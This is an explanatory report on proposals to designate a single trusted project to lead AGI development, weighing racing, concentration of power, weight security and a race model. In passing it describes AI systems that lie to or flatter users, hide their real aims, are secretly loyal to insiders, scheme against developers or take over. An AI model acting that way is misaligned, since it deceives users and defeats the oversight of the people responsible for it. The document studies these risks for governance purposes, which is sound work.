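# Should one trusted project lead AI development? The case for designating a single leader and the risks of trying

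## The proposal and its four versions

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence, and they compete to build the next version first. Some researchers and officials think this competition is dangerous, and that advanced AI would be safer if one well-governed project led and the others stopped competing with it. Since 2018 the idea has appeared as a company's promise, a plan for a national programme and a draft treaty. Its supporters disagree about who should pick the leader and what would make the others stop competing.

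### What the labs are trying to build

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their day. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies that explicitly aim to exceed human performance at most cognitive tasks. To train a model, a lab runs an enormous calculation on thousands of specialised chips. People in the field call the chips, and the software and data centres around them, "compute". They measure the size of a training run in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying for the training.

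The goal is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but there is no agreed threshold for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts guided, defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a system could qualify and still fail at many other tasks. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research group Forethought, sets a higher bar, requiring AGI to do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. These differences matter if somebody makes a promise that takes effect when a rival is "close to AGI", because two honest parties can disagree about whether that has happened.

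Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many people who worry about AGI do so because they expect superintelligence to follow quickly. In their view, an AI that can do AI research could help build a successor that is even better at it, in a loop they call an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows how fast this loop would run or how long it would last. If it ran fast, a developer a few months ahead at the start could be very far ahead by the end.

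### Why a race can cut into safety work

A race is competition in which each developer gains by being first and is tempted to cut safety work to get there. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, explains how this happens. Suppose several companies are developing similar systems, and each wants to place as high as it can. If one moves money and staff from safety testing to development, its chance of winning rises and the others' chances fall. The others can recover their old chances by making the same cut, so they make it. Each company's chance of winning is then roughly what it would have been without the cuts, but every system is riskier. In a bad case, the cuts go so deep that winning is barely worthwhile. Economists call this a collective action problem because every company would have preferred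 that nobody cut, yet each had reason to cut given what it expected the others to do.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the argument assumes being first is worth a good deal. In many markets followers do better, because they can copy the leader's research and wait for the rules to settle. The argument also assumes that the law is weak. Drug companies hurry to market too, but liability and regulation have probably made safety failures expensive enough to keep their standards up.

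Competition can also improve safety. Rivals have reason to scrutinise each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly says that competitive pressure can lower safety but does not always do so, and that analysts have to establish the effect in each setting. Concern about competition is still common. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, treats competitive dynamics as a risk in its own right, because developers in a hurry are more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems.

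The lead is the gap, in capability or time, between the first developer and the second. A developer with a week's lead that stops for a month of tests will probably fall to second place, while one with a year's lead can stop for the month and still be first. A larger lead therefore gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. Forethought argues that, oddly, a country that speeds up early may race less later, because it has gained more time to pause. But a rival that steals the leader's model weights erases the lead by starting from the same point.

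### One leader, and four ways to get one

In its simplest form, the proposal is to make one project's lead so secure that it has no need to hurry. That project would build the most advanced systems without competitors and spend as long on safety as the work requires. This goes well beyond asking rivals to maintain their safety standards. Askell and colleagues note that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else, whereas a single project would end the competition. A designated leader also differs from a lab that happens to be ahead, because the other labs have agreed, or been ordered, to let it lead.

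Labs could voluntarily defer to whichever responsible lab is closest to AGI. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains a promise of this kind, to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that gets close first. The followers designate the leader in this version, because each lab decides for itself whether a rival deserves its help. The promise binds only the lab that makes it, and only that lab's conscience and reputation enforce it. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) describes how such commitments can fail, using the example of responsible scaling policies, in which a lab sets out the tests and precautions it will apply as its models grow stronger. Miotti objected that these policies let a company break its own rules if the company itself judged a competitor dangerous enough. A lab that promises to defer would similarly be the judge of whether a competitor was safe enough to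 assist.

A government could instead create a project or pick one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recounts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. The state would not need to own the labs. Aschenbrenner envisions something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a government could centralise development without literal nationalisation and get much the same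 result.

In this version the government designates the leader and uses its laws, contracts and money to bind the companies within its reach. But an American project has no authority over foreign developers, such as those in China. Barnett and Scher, who consider the strategy reckless, write that the project would therefore need to turn its lead into an advantage so large that it could shut down rival projects abroad, and perhaps force other countries into an order under American leadership.

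Several states could set up a project together and give it a monopoly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest design, in which only MAGIC could legally develop advanced AI anywhere in the world. Member states would order cloud-computing companies, which supply the chips for most AI training, to block any outside run above 10^24 FLOP, which Miotti puts at around the size of ChatGPT. Member states would then track advanced chips, which inspectors can find because they are physical objects, and refuse to export them, or the equipment for making them, to states that stayed out or broke the rules. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so the limit would have to keep falling. They leave aside whether states would agree to the plan.

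Other international designs rely more on incentives. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would absorb the remaining labs without banning anyone. Chipmakers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else, which might reduce the number of projects from about four to one. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite consortium, would combine a ban among its members with rewards for outsiders who stop frontier training and a trade cut-off for those who do not. In each design, the founding states designate the project. The treaty binds the states that sign it and the companies under their jurisdiction, and affects everyone else only through chips and trade.

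In the last version, nobody designates a leader. One private lab pulls so far ahead that the others give up or settle for a smaller business behind it. This might happen because of rising costs. Forethought reasons that if AGI would earn R in total and training it costs C, two equal projects would earn R/2 each, so a second project is profitable only when R is more than 2C. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of projects, though not necessarily to one. An intelligence explosion might produce a single leader faster. Forethought argues that the first project to go through one could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Until then, only discouragement keeps rivals out, but afterwards the leader might be powerful enough to exclude them. A private company would probably not hold that position for long, because its home government can monitor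 it and take it over by force, which would turn it into a hastily arranged national project.

### What has to hold

All four versions depend on the same conditions, the first of which is that somebody can identify the right project. That means judging which project is nearest to AGI and which is responsible, and both judgements are hard. Barnett and Scher list how to measure one country's lead over another among their open research questions. Askell and colleagues note that customers and regulators have little means of telling how safe a complex AI system is, and that developers themselves may be overconfident. In the version where one lab simply pulls ahead, nobody judges whether it is responsible, so the fastest lab leads even if it is careless.

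The project must also be trustworthy, and remain so once it has no competitors. Forethought doubts that written safeguards would restrain it as well as rivals would. A company in a market shares access or submits to oversight to survive, while a single project does so as a matter of policy, which is easier to reverse. *Situational Awareness* treats the trust problem as a reason for government control. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, constitutions and the military chain of command have restrained state power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested." Forethought worries instead that a project close to the state leaves fewer independent centres of power to restrain either of them. Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of a national project is about whether government control would make it more trustworthy.

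The others then have to comply, including rival labs, foreign states, and the investors and researchers who could leave and start again. Their compliance also has to be visible, or each party will suspect the rest of cheating. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a large joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre, could help, because a country that has spent vast sums on it is less likely to be hiding another project of the same scale. Hausenloy and colleagues want as many member states as possible so that the ban holds everywhere, but they acknowledge that broad participation makes secrets harder to keep.

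Finally, the arrangement has to last as long as the safety work does, and estimates of how long that will take vary widely. Forethought thinks a leader would gain a great deal from being able to pause for just a few months at a time. Barnett and Scher think researchers may need decades to learn how to reliably shape the goals of advanced AI systems. A six-month truce might be enough if Forethought is right, but it would be nearly useless if Barnett and Scher are.

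### How an attempt can fail

An attempt to designate a leader fails if the other labs keep competing or if it creates a new competitor. The most obvious failure is that no lab stops. Each lab may agree that there should be one leader but believe that it should be the leader itself, or decide that no rival is close enough or safe enough to deserve its help. The race then continues much as before, with some time wasted and perhaps less goodwill.

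The attempt can also add a competitor to the race. This happens when people who trust none of the existing labs found a new one, intending it to be the responsible leader, and it succeeds technically while the older labs carry on. Whatever its founders' motives, the new lab faces the same pressure that Askell and colleagues describe, and it gives its competitors another reason to hurry.

Parties excluded from the leading project may build their own. Forethought expects that if the United States merged its projects, China would probably speed up and try harder to steal model weights, so the American lead might stay the same or even shrink. Forethought also imagines allied democracies outside an American project threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI". Countries that feared permanent domination might go further and skimp on safety to catch up, or attack data centres.

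The leader itself can also go wrong, because someone captures it or because its aims change. The worst case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* is a central organisation that lets an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise the technology. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. Insiders might also secretly build an AI that is loyal to them, and Forethought notes that with only one project there would be fewer independent experts able to expose it. A leader that goes wrong after its rivals have stood down has no competitor left to check it, whereas when the other attempts fail, several developers remain and can still check one another.

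## Arguments for one project and for several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, December 2024, updated March 2025), Davidson and Hadshar ask what would change if the United States merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leader. They call development centralised only when a single project does all the pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Several labs under strict government licences would still count as several projects. They mostly equate "western" with American, because they expect no serious AGI developer to appear outside the United States and China in time.

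They compare the two arrangements on racing, concentration of power and information security, and conclude, without much confidence, against a single project. Readers on the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum challenged many steps in their argument, and both authors replied.

### Racing at home and abroad

Merging the American labs would end the competition between them. Davidson and Hadshar think this gain is smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still race each other and a government can restrain several labs by regulation. They think the fair comparison is between one project and several well-regulated ones. Competition also makes rivals scrutinise each other, and it might improve safety through customers, who may choose the safer product if they can tell which one it is.

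One LessWrong commenter doubted that competition had worked this way, arguing that labs had shared little safety research that a competitor could build into a product, and that customers did not seem to mind when OpenAI's safety team disappeared. Davidson replied that customers have a selfish reason to want an AI that serves them, and that they could rely on a regulator to check the evidence. Later events somewhat supported the commenter. Several companies released models that blatantly lied, and many users switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Companies do respond to faults that people notice, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much. But an AI that was hiding its real aims would probably behave well in everyday use and give customers nothing to complain about, so competition is a poor check on the fault that most worries people who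 fear losing control of AI.

The race with China is different because no American regulator can restrain both sides. Here the argument for one project depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the United States is a year ahead, and pooling all its chips brings American AGI forward by six months while China's date stays the same. The lead grows to eighteen months, so the project can spend more time on safety without falling behind. Davidson and Hadshar note that this reasoning is most reliable when the winner takes nearly everything and both countries act rationally and judge the lead correctly.

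But China would probably speed up too. If it also gains six months by merging its own labs, the lead is back to a year and both countries reach AGI sooner, with less time for safety research. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And a government that had centralised to beat China would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a bigger lead.

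Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends mostly on how China responds and whether it has enough chips to respond effectively. A commenter suggested that the project's purpose might matter too, since the United States could centralise to make AI safe. One author thought this much less likely than a project to beat China, because rhetoric about beating China was already so common. An attempt to centralise could easily fail by provoking China into an all-out effort and then stalling at home.

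### Would a single project be faster?

The argument about the lead assumes that pooling speeds up American development. The best estimates come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. Berg and Ho imagine a government programme that takes over private AI chips and spends the same share of national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, around $244 billion a year. They estimate that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the trend. They think the government could supply the 7.4 gigawatts of power the chips would need, which is more than New York City uses on average.

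Much of that acceleration requires new money. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing compute, with no other help, would bring scaling forward by about a year. Pooling would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which is consistent with that estimate because frontier training compute had been growing about fourfold a year.

Later figures point to a similar gain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably over one million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier divisions of Google and Meta together may have used about 15% of the world's operational supply, or some 2.4 million. The total is a little under six million, three to four times what OpenAI had. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold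 a year, so a merger of all five would have given it the compute it was otherwise on course to reach in somewhat less than a year. These estimates are tentative, especially for Google and Meta.

The gain also comes only once, and it could be smaller later. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's compute. If the two ended up with most of it, split equally, merging them would only double the leader's supply, which is about six months of growth at the same pace. A government could also seize the chips that frontier labs do not use, but that would take them from cloud customers and other kinds of AI.

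More chips do not translate directly into faster progress. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that larger projects take longer to get from initial decision to working product. Berg and Ho add that labs need time for smaller trial runs before a very large one, which may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

Xavier O'Rourke, replying to Forethought on the EA Forum, pointed out that an AI project's speed also depends on management, through thousands of small decisions about hiring, data, code and which research to pursue. A badly run organisation with ten times the budget might achieve less than a well-run one, and a lone project would probably be worse managed than the best of several competitors. Hadshar tentatively agreed that centralising was more likely to slow things down, though she said that a large enough gain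 in compute could change her mind. Berg and Ho's fourfold to fivefold gain is substantial, but bad management could waste it too if it can waste a tenfold advantage.

A single project can bet on one approach for too long. A LessWrong commenter offered nuclear fusion as an example. Many groups were trying different reactor designs in the 1960s. Then supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the government funding for about half a century, and progress became very slow. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets, materials and electronics, so the field may have centralised because the problem was hard. The example cannot show how much time a field loses by betting on one approach.

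On this evidence, a competent merger could bring American AGI forward by up to a year, and an incompetent one could delay it. Only the gain from pooling has been estimated, and the loss from bureaucracy could be as large or larger.

People also disagree about whether a delay would be bad. Davidson and Hadshar count bureaucracy against a single project because it could shrink the lead over China. The commenter who raised fusion thought the slowdown was the most important consideration they had missed, and Davidson and Hadshar took this as a point in favour of centralising, since it would give more time to make AI safe. The reply called that position reasonable, but objected to a slowdown that also makes the project less competent. A supporter can't count both benefits in full, because a slow project gives the world more time before AGI but may lose the United States the lead that was supposed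 to let it pause.

### Power in fewer hands

Davidson and Hadshar's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. Competing labs sell access to their best models because they would otherwise lose customers to rivals. A lone project could keep its best model for its own use and sell a weaker one at a high price. Everyone else would then be much less capable than the project and less able to resist it. The project would also be closer to the government, because the president has limited attention and the White House would be more involved in a single AGI project than in any one of six.

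Both effects make a coup easier, and so does the shortage of outside experts who could expose a secretly loyal AI. A small group that controlled the only project would have sole access to the most capable systems. *AI-enabled power grabs*, from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recommends that several parties hold powerful AI capabilities so that they can check one another, though it warns that wide distribution also has risks.

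Better design could reduce the danger. The law might bar the project from lobbying, advertising or investing in media companies, and might limit it to pre-training, leaving private companies to adapt and sell the resulting models. But Davidson and Hadshar had seen no plan that looked robust enough.

How much this should count against a single project depends on how concentrated power would be without one, and it is already fairly concentrated. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier. He wants a well-funded research commons, which goes well beyond having five labs instead of one.

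A fast intelligence explosion could make the number of labs matter much less. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might then decide whether anyone else gets power back. To prevent this, Forethought's analysis of a western project suggests that regulators could oversee how the leader trains and uses its AI, make it sell cheap access to nearly its best models, and require it to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute also counts gains from better algorithms.) The weights rule might work well at today's pace, when a tenfold increase takes many months. But if AI research sped up enough for the leader to make that gain in a few weeks, rivals' models would still be far less capable.

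Having several labs could even make some abuses easier. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that an executive in a fierce race can more easily justify skipping the checks that would reveal hidden loyalties. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* raises the further difficulty that a highly automated company is easier to seize, because it depends on fewer people who could refuse to cooperate. The government itself might seize it, and would then hold the concentrated power.

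### The "One Ring"

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, worries more about how power would change the people who held it than about what a powerful project could do, which is the focus of the arguments so far. The title refers to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to dominate the world. Wise characters refuse it because they fear what they would become.

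Cotton-Barratt thinks most people and organisations want a mixture of good and selfish things. They behave well partly because others reward good behaviour and punish bad, and over time this pressure shapes what they want. Someone with enough power escapes the pressure. Others also stop bringing them bad news, which distorts their picture of the world. People who will do somewhat unethical things to gain power are more likely to end up with it, and a project that expects to become very powerful will attract them. Even a well-meaning leader has a reason to put off sharing power, since keeping it leaves more options open.

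He also objects that a project with enough power to take over the world leaves everyone else living at its mercy, however it uses that power. He compares this to slavery under a kind master. An international coalition would be better, but still somewhat illegitimate unless citizens had agreed to it. Three projects would help, in his view, because they would have to compete for customers and could punish one another for bad behaviour. He admits that they might collude, and that three is still a small number.

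Cotton-Barratt says the essay is deliberately one-sided. He leaves open whether a single project might be inevitable or the best option available, and wants whoever makes the decision to feel its downsides. In a later comment on the LessWrong version, *AI centralization and the One Ring*, he wrote that he would now mostly point people to more substantive research.

One reader there objected that OpenAI had acted against its own charter and no other centre of power had stopped it, so the social pressure Cotton-Barratt relies on was already failing even with several labs. Another agreed that giving a few people such power would be very bad, but thought a decentralised race would be very bad too, and wanted more attention to oversight and incentives, which matter however many projects there are. Cotton-Barratt plausibly explains why a trustworthy project might not stay trustworthy, but he does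 not estimate how likely this is, so his argument can't be weighed directly against the chance that a race ends in disaster.

### Protecting the model weights

A single project can keep its lead only if nobody steals the model. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. If so, the current arrangement is badly insecure. But a merger wouldn't automatically fix that, because the new project would probably hire many of the same people.

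There are good reasons to expect one project to be more secure. It would have fewer separate systems to defend, more money to defend them with and closer access to government security expertise. The "attack surface", meaning all the places where an attacker might get in, grows with both the number of projects and their total size. Each project has its own networks and software, and every employee and building is a possible way in. In an example from Davidson and Hadshar, the government merges three labs with 100 employees each, then hires heavily to beat China. The resulting project might have 1,000 employees, giving attackers more people to bribe or deceive.

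A commenter tried to quantify the advantage of having one target, using made-up numbers. In the example, an attacker has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. With three labs the attacker has three chances, though each might fall to 33% because the effort is split and each lab is a less tempting target. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. By the same formula, three labs are as safe as one project only if the chance at each falls to about 21%. The calculation assumes that the thefts are independent and that every lab's model is equally worth stealing. If the other labs are far behind the leader, theft from them matters less, but they also do less to balance the leader's power.

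Hadshar and Davidson argue that several labs don't have to be as secure as one would be, as long as each is secure enough. One of them expected the US government to be able to bring between two and five projects up to level 4, and perhaps level 5, on a five-level security scale whose top levels are meant to withstand attacks by capable states. Companies might pay for this themselves if the government made it a condition of doing business and the profits were large enough. Hadshar and Davidson concede, however, that they are not security experts.

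A single project might also attract more determined attacks. Another commenter thought this argument confused centralisation with capability. Centralising might produce more capable models sooner, and those would be more worth stealing, but China would want the weights of equally capable models just as much from one lab as from another. One author disagreed, arguing that an all-out American project would convince China that AGI was decisive and that the United States meant to dominate, which might lead China to attack earlier, before the project had finished its defences.

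The net effect could depend on the thief. A better-defended project would probably keep out criminals and weaker states, whose motives have little to do with American policy. But China has far more skill and would have a new reason to try. Davidson and Hadshar therefore think centralising is more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to stop China from getting it.

### Every project is another draw

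Perhaps the strongest argument for a single project came from the LessWrong comments. Any AGI could turn out to be aligned (doing what people intend) or misaligned (having harmful aims of its own), so more projects mean more chances of a misaligned one. If each project has an independent probability p of producing a misaligned AGI, the chance that at least one of n projects does so is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With the commenter's illustrative p of 5%, that chance is 5% for one project, 14% for three and 26% for six. The risk grows with n even if no project cuts corners on safety, and racing would increase it further by raising p.

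If an attempt to create a leader instead added a fourth lab to three existing ones, the risk would rise from 14% to about 19%. The new lab would have to improve safety elsewhere by enough to offset that increase.

The argument also assumes that one misaligned AGI does more harm than an aligned one can prevent. The commenter thought attackers have the advantage because people die easily, threats against their families might be enough to control them, and assassins have killed about 8% of US presidents in office. In a related argument, Scher expects superintelligent AI to compress about a century of technological progress into five years, producing many lethal technologies, and thinks aligned AIs will fail to defend against at least one of them. Anyone who disagrees has to believe that every one of them has a workable defence. These are intuitions about weapons nobody has built, but they are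 not obviously wrong.

Hadshar answered that more projects also mean more attempts to get alignment right, and that she was more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one among powerful aligned systems. Davidson went further, arguing that one good lab might save the rest. It could find and share a reliable alignment method, or produce convincing evidence that standard training leads AIs to scheme against their developers. It could also show that careful development can succeed commercially, which would leave other labs with no excuse for being less careful. The commenter thought these outcomes, if they happened, were respectively 75%, 30% and 20% likely to make a meaningful difference, and doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors.

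Davidson preferred having five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to having one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The five projects would produce two aligned AGIs and three misaligned ones, which is the better bet only if the aligned AGIs have more than a 40% chance of protecting everyone from the misaligned ones. Most of the disagreement is about how likely that protection is. The number of projects matters less if they all use similar methods, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together.

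Davidson thought that one good lab would outweigh a bad one at late-2024 capabilities and for a few years after. He accepted that this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world. So even on his view, the case for several projects gets weaker as AI improves.

### Stopping, and the risk of collusion

It is also easier to stop one project than many. Fewer people have to agree, and nobody has to worry that a domestic rival will carry on. If researchers saw early signs that their AI was scheming, a single project could investigate before training a stronger model, whereas a lab with competitors might feel that it couldn't wait. In a reply in the comments, Davidson and Hadshar simply agree that one project is easier to stop. A government that closely supervised several labs could order them all to pause, but it would need enough skilled people to supervise them,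 most of whom might prefer to work at the labs. China would be outside the agreement in either case.

Having several labs might also fail to bring the benefits of competition. One commenter imagined that starting to sell a model costs $10 million and that a company with no competitors would earn $100 million. If several companies sell, prices fall to the cost of running the model, and each loses its $10 million. Each company knows that the others would follow if it started selling, so all of them might keep their best models to themselves, even without an explicit agreement.

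Davidson and Hadshar were sceptical of the idea, since any of the companies could stop cooperating and all of them need revenue eventually. The commenter added that a basic service may be cheap to set up, that the first seller keeps many of its customers even after others catch up, and that companies rarely leave a profitable market empty. Companies could still collude over prices or safety information, but the form of collusion discussed here gives little reason to prefer a monopoly.

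### The verdict and its weakest premises

Forethought's analysis concludes that centralising AI development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. Davidson and Hadshar see little benefit to offset this danger, because they expect China to respond, the government to secure several labs, and regulation to control racing among them.

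The premise about regulation looks weakest. When a reader asked which rules it meant, Hadshar listed compute thresholds, required tests, transparency, security standards and perhaps licences, and said she hadn't thought much about it. The comparison between one project and several depends on this premise, because several unregulated labs would look much worse than several regulated ones. The commenter who made the argument about draws thought that rules strict enough to work would amount to centralisation. Davidson disagreed, arguing that a regulator that approves each training run still doesn't give one project sole control of the technology.

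If the government can't regulate well, though, it may not run a project well either. Davidson and Hadshar note that both arrangements need a competent government to turn out well. One commenter who was very worried about misaligned AI opposed an American project because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who would ignore the dangers.

Their estimate of the risk from misalignment matters almost as much. They put it below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and hadn't modelled how it trades off against the risk of dictatorship. A reader pointed out that concentrated human power is only a problem if humans stay in control of the AI. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is likely should care most about how careful the first project is. The authors replied that a single project might still make the race with China worse, and that some human dictatorships could be worse than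 extinction. That answers the claim that a high risk of takeover settles the question, but it doesn't show that their own conclusion would hold if the risk were much higher than they think.

They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and would rather people worked on improving both arrangements. In a later exchange about companies releasing dishonest models, someone who appears to be Davidson wrote that he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

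## Models, experiments and war games of AI races

Nobody can directly observe whether two projects are safer than one or six, because there has been only one race to build AGI and it isn't over. Researchers have instead built mathematical models of races, paid people to play simplified ones, and run war games.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

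A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible lead in capability. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins anyway, so there is little to gain from being careless.

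If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader wants to be as careful as it can without being overtaken. When the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team stays behind, the leader wins and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − e)s. Staying behind is at least as good when (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

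With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. Doubling the lead has the same effect as halving the enmity.

More teams make the race more dangerous because they shrink the gap between the two most capable teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity the average risk of disaster is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 67% for two teams, 75% for three, 80% for four and 86% for six. A lone team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety and the risk is zero. On these assumptions, going from six projects to two removes less than a quarter of the risk, and going from two to one removes the rest. This supports a single project much more strongly than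 a modest reduction in the number of labs, but it depends on a lone team being perfectly safe.

### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make a race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, the cut only adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

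With four teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is 61% when every team knows every team's capability, and 68% when each team knows only its own. Teams that don't know their relative capabilities can't tell that they are in a close race, while a team that knows only that it is weak has good reason to take risks.

More competitors can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be weak. When μ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. When μ is 1, adding teams raises the risk, as it usually does, from 56% to 72%. Armstrong and colleagues think that splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations, and that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way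 to change the number of teams.

Designating a leader requires finding out which lab is ahead, so if the attempt fails, the labs go back to racing with better information about each other. In the four-team example, this information raises the risk if the teams previously knew nothing about capabilities, but lowers it slightly if each already knew its own. Today's labs probably fall between these two cases, since they publish test results for released models but say less about unreleased ones.

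### What a failed attempt would cost

The model can also illustrate when trying to create a single project would be worth the risk of failure. The calculation below uses Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, but it is only an illustration and is not theirs.

Suppose four teams are racing at full enmity, so the risk of disaster is 0.80, and someone tries to unite them. If the attempt succeeds, there is one project with some remaining risk r. If it fails, there is a fifth team and the risk is 0.83. The attempt reduces the expected risk if its chance of success is greater than (F − N)/(F − r), where N is the risk now and F is the risk after a failure. This threshold is 4% if r = 0 and 10% if r = 0.5.

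Those thresholds are very low because a race among four bitter rivals is already so dangerous that a fifth makes little difference. The result changes if the teams start on better terms and the attempt turns them against each other.

| Before the attempt | After a failure | Chance of success needed if r = 0 | Chance of success needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teams, e = 1 (risk 0.80) | Five teams, e = 1 (risk 0.83) | 4% | 10% |
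| Four teams, e = 0.5 (risk 0.61) | Five teams, e = 0.5 (risk 0.67) | 9% | 35% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 (risk 0.61) | Four teams, e = 1 (risk 0.80) | 23% | 63% |
| Four teams, e = 0.5 (risk 0.61) | Five teams, e = 1 (risk 0.83) | about 26% | 66% |

Most of the damage in the last row comes from the increase in enmity. Even if nobody founds a new lab, an attempt that leaves the existing labs hostile needs a 23% chance of success at r = 0, compared with 9% for one that adds a lab but doesn't change relations. So people who think the labs already regard each other's success as a catastrophe should be willing to try even with a low chance of success, while those who think the labs are on tolerable terms should worry more about making enemies than about adding a competitor.

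The biggest weakness of the example is that r is an assumption. In the original model, r is zero for a lone team. A real project might take every precaution it knows of and still get alignment wrong. It might also fall into the wrong hands, a kind of disaster the model leaves out. If r is above 0.61, an attempt that starts from the calmer race isn't justified, however likely it is to succeed. Supporters and critics of a single project disagree mainly about r, and the calculation shows how much depends on its value but doesn't help settle what it is.

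The result also depends on μ. If μ is 5 and enmity is 1, the risk is 0.33 with four teams and 0.39 with five. An attempt then needs a 15% chance of success to reduce the risk when r = 0. It cannot reduce the risk when r = 0.5, because the single project would be more dangerous than the race.

The model also assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If each lab's AGI adds another chance of misalignment, as a commenter argued against Davidson and Hadshar, a fifth team does more harm than the table suggests. And the model treats the new lab as an average competitor, but a lab that started far behind would barely affect the leader's gap, and one founded by the leader's best researchers might eliminate it.

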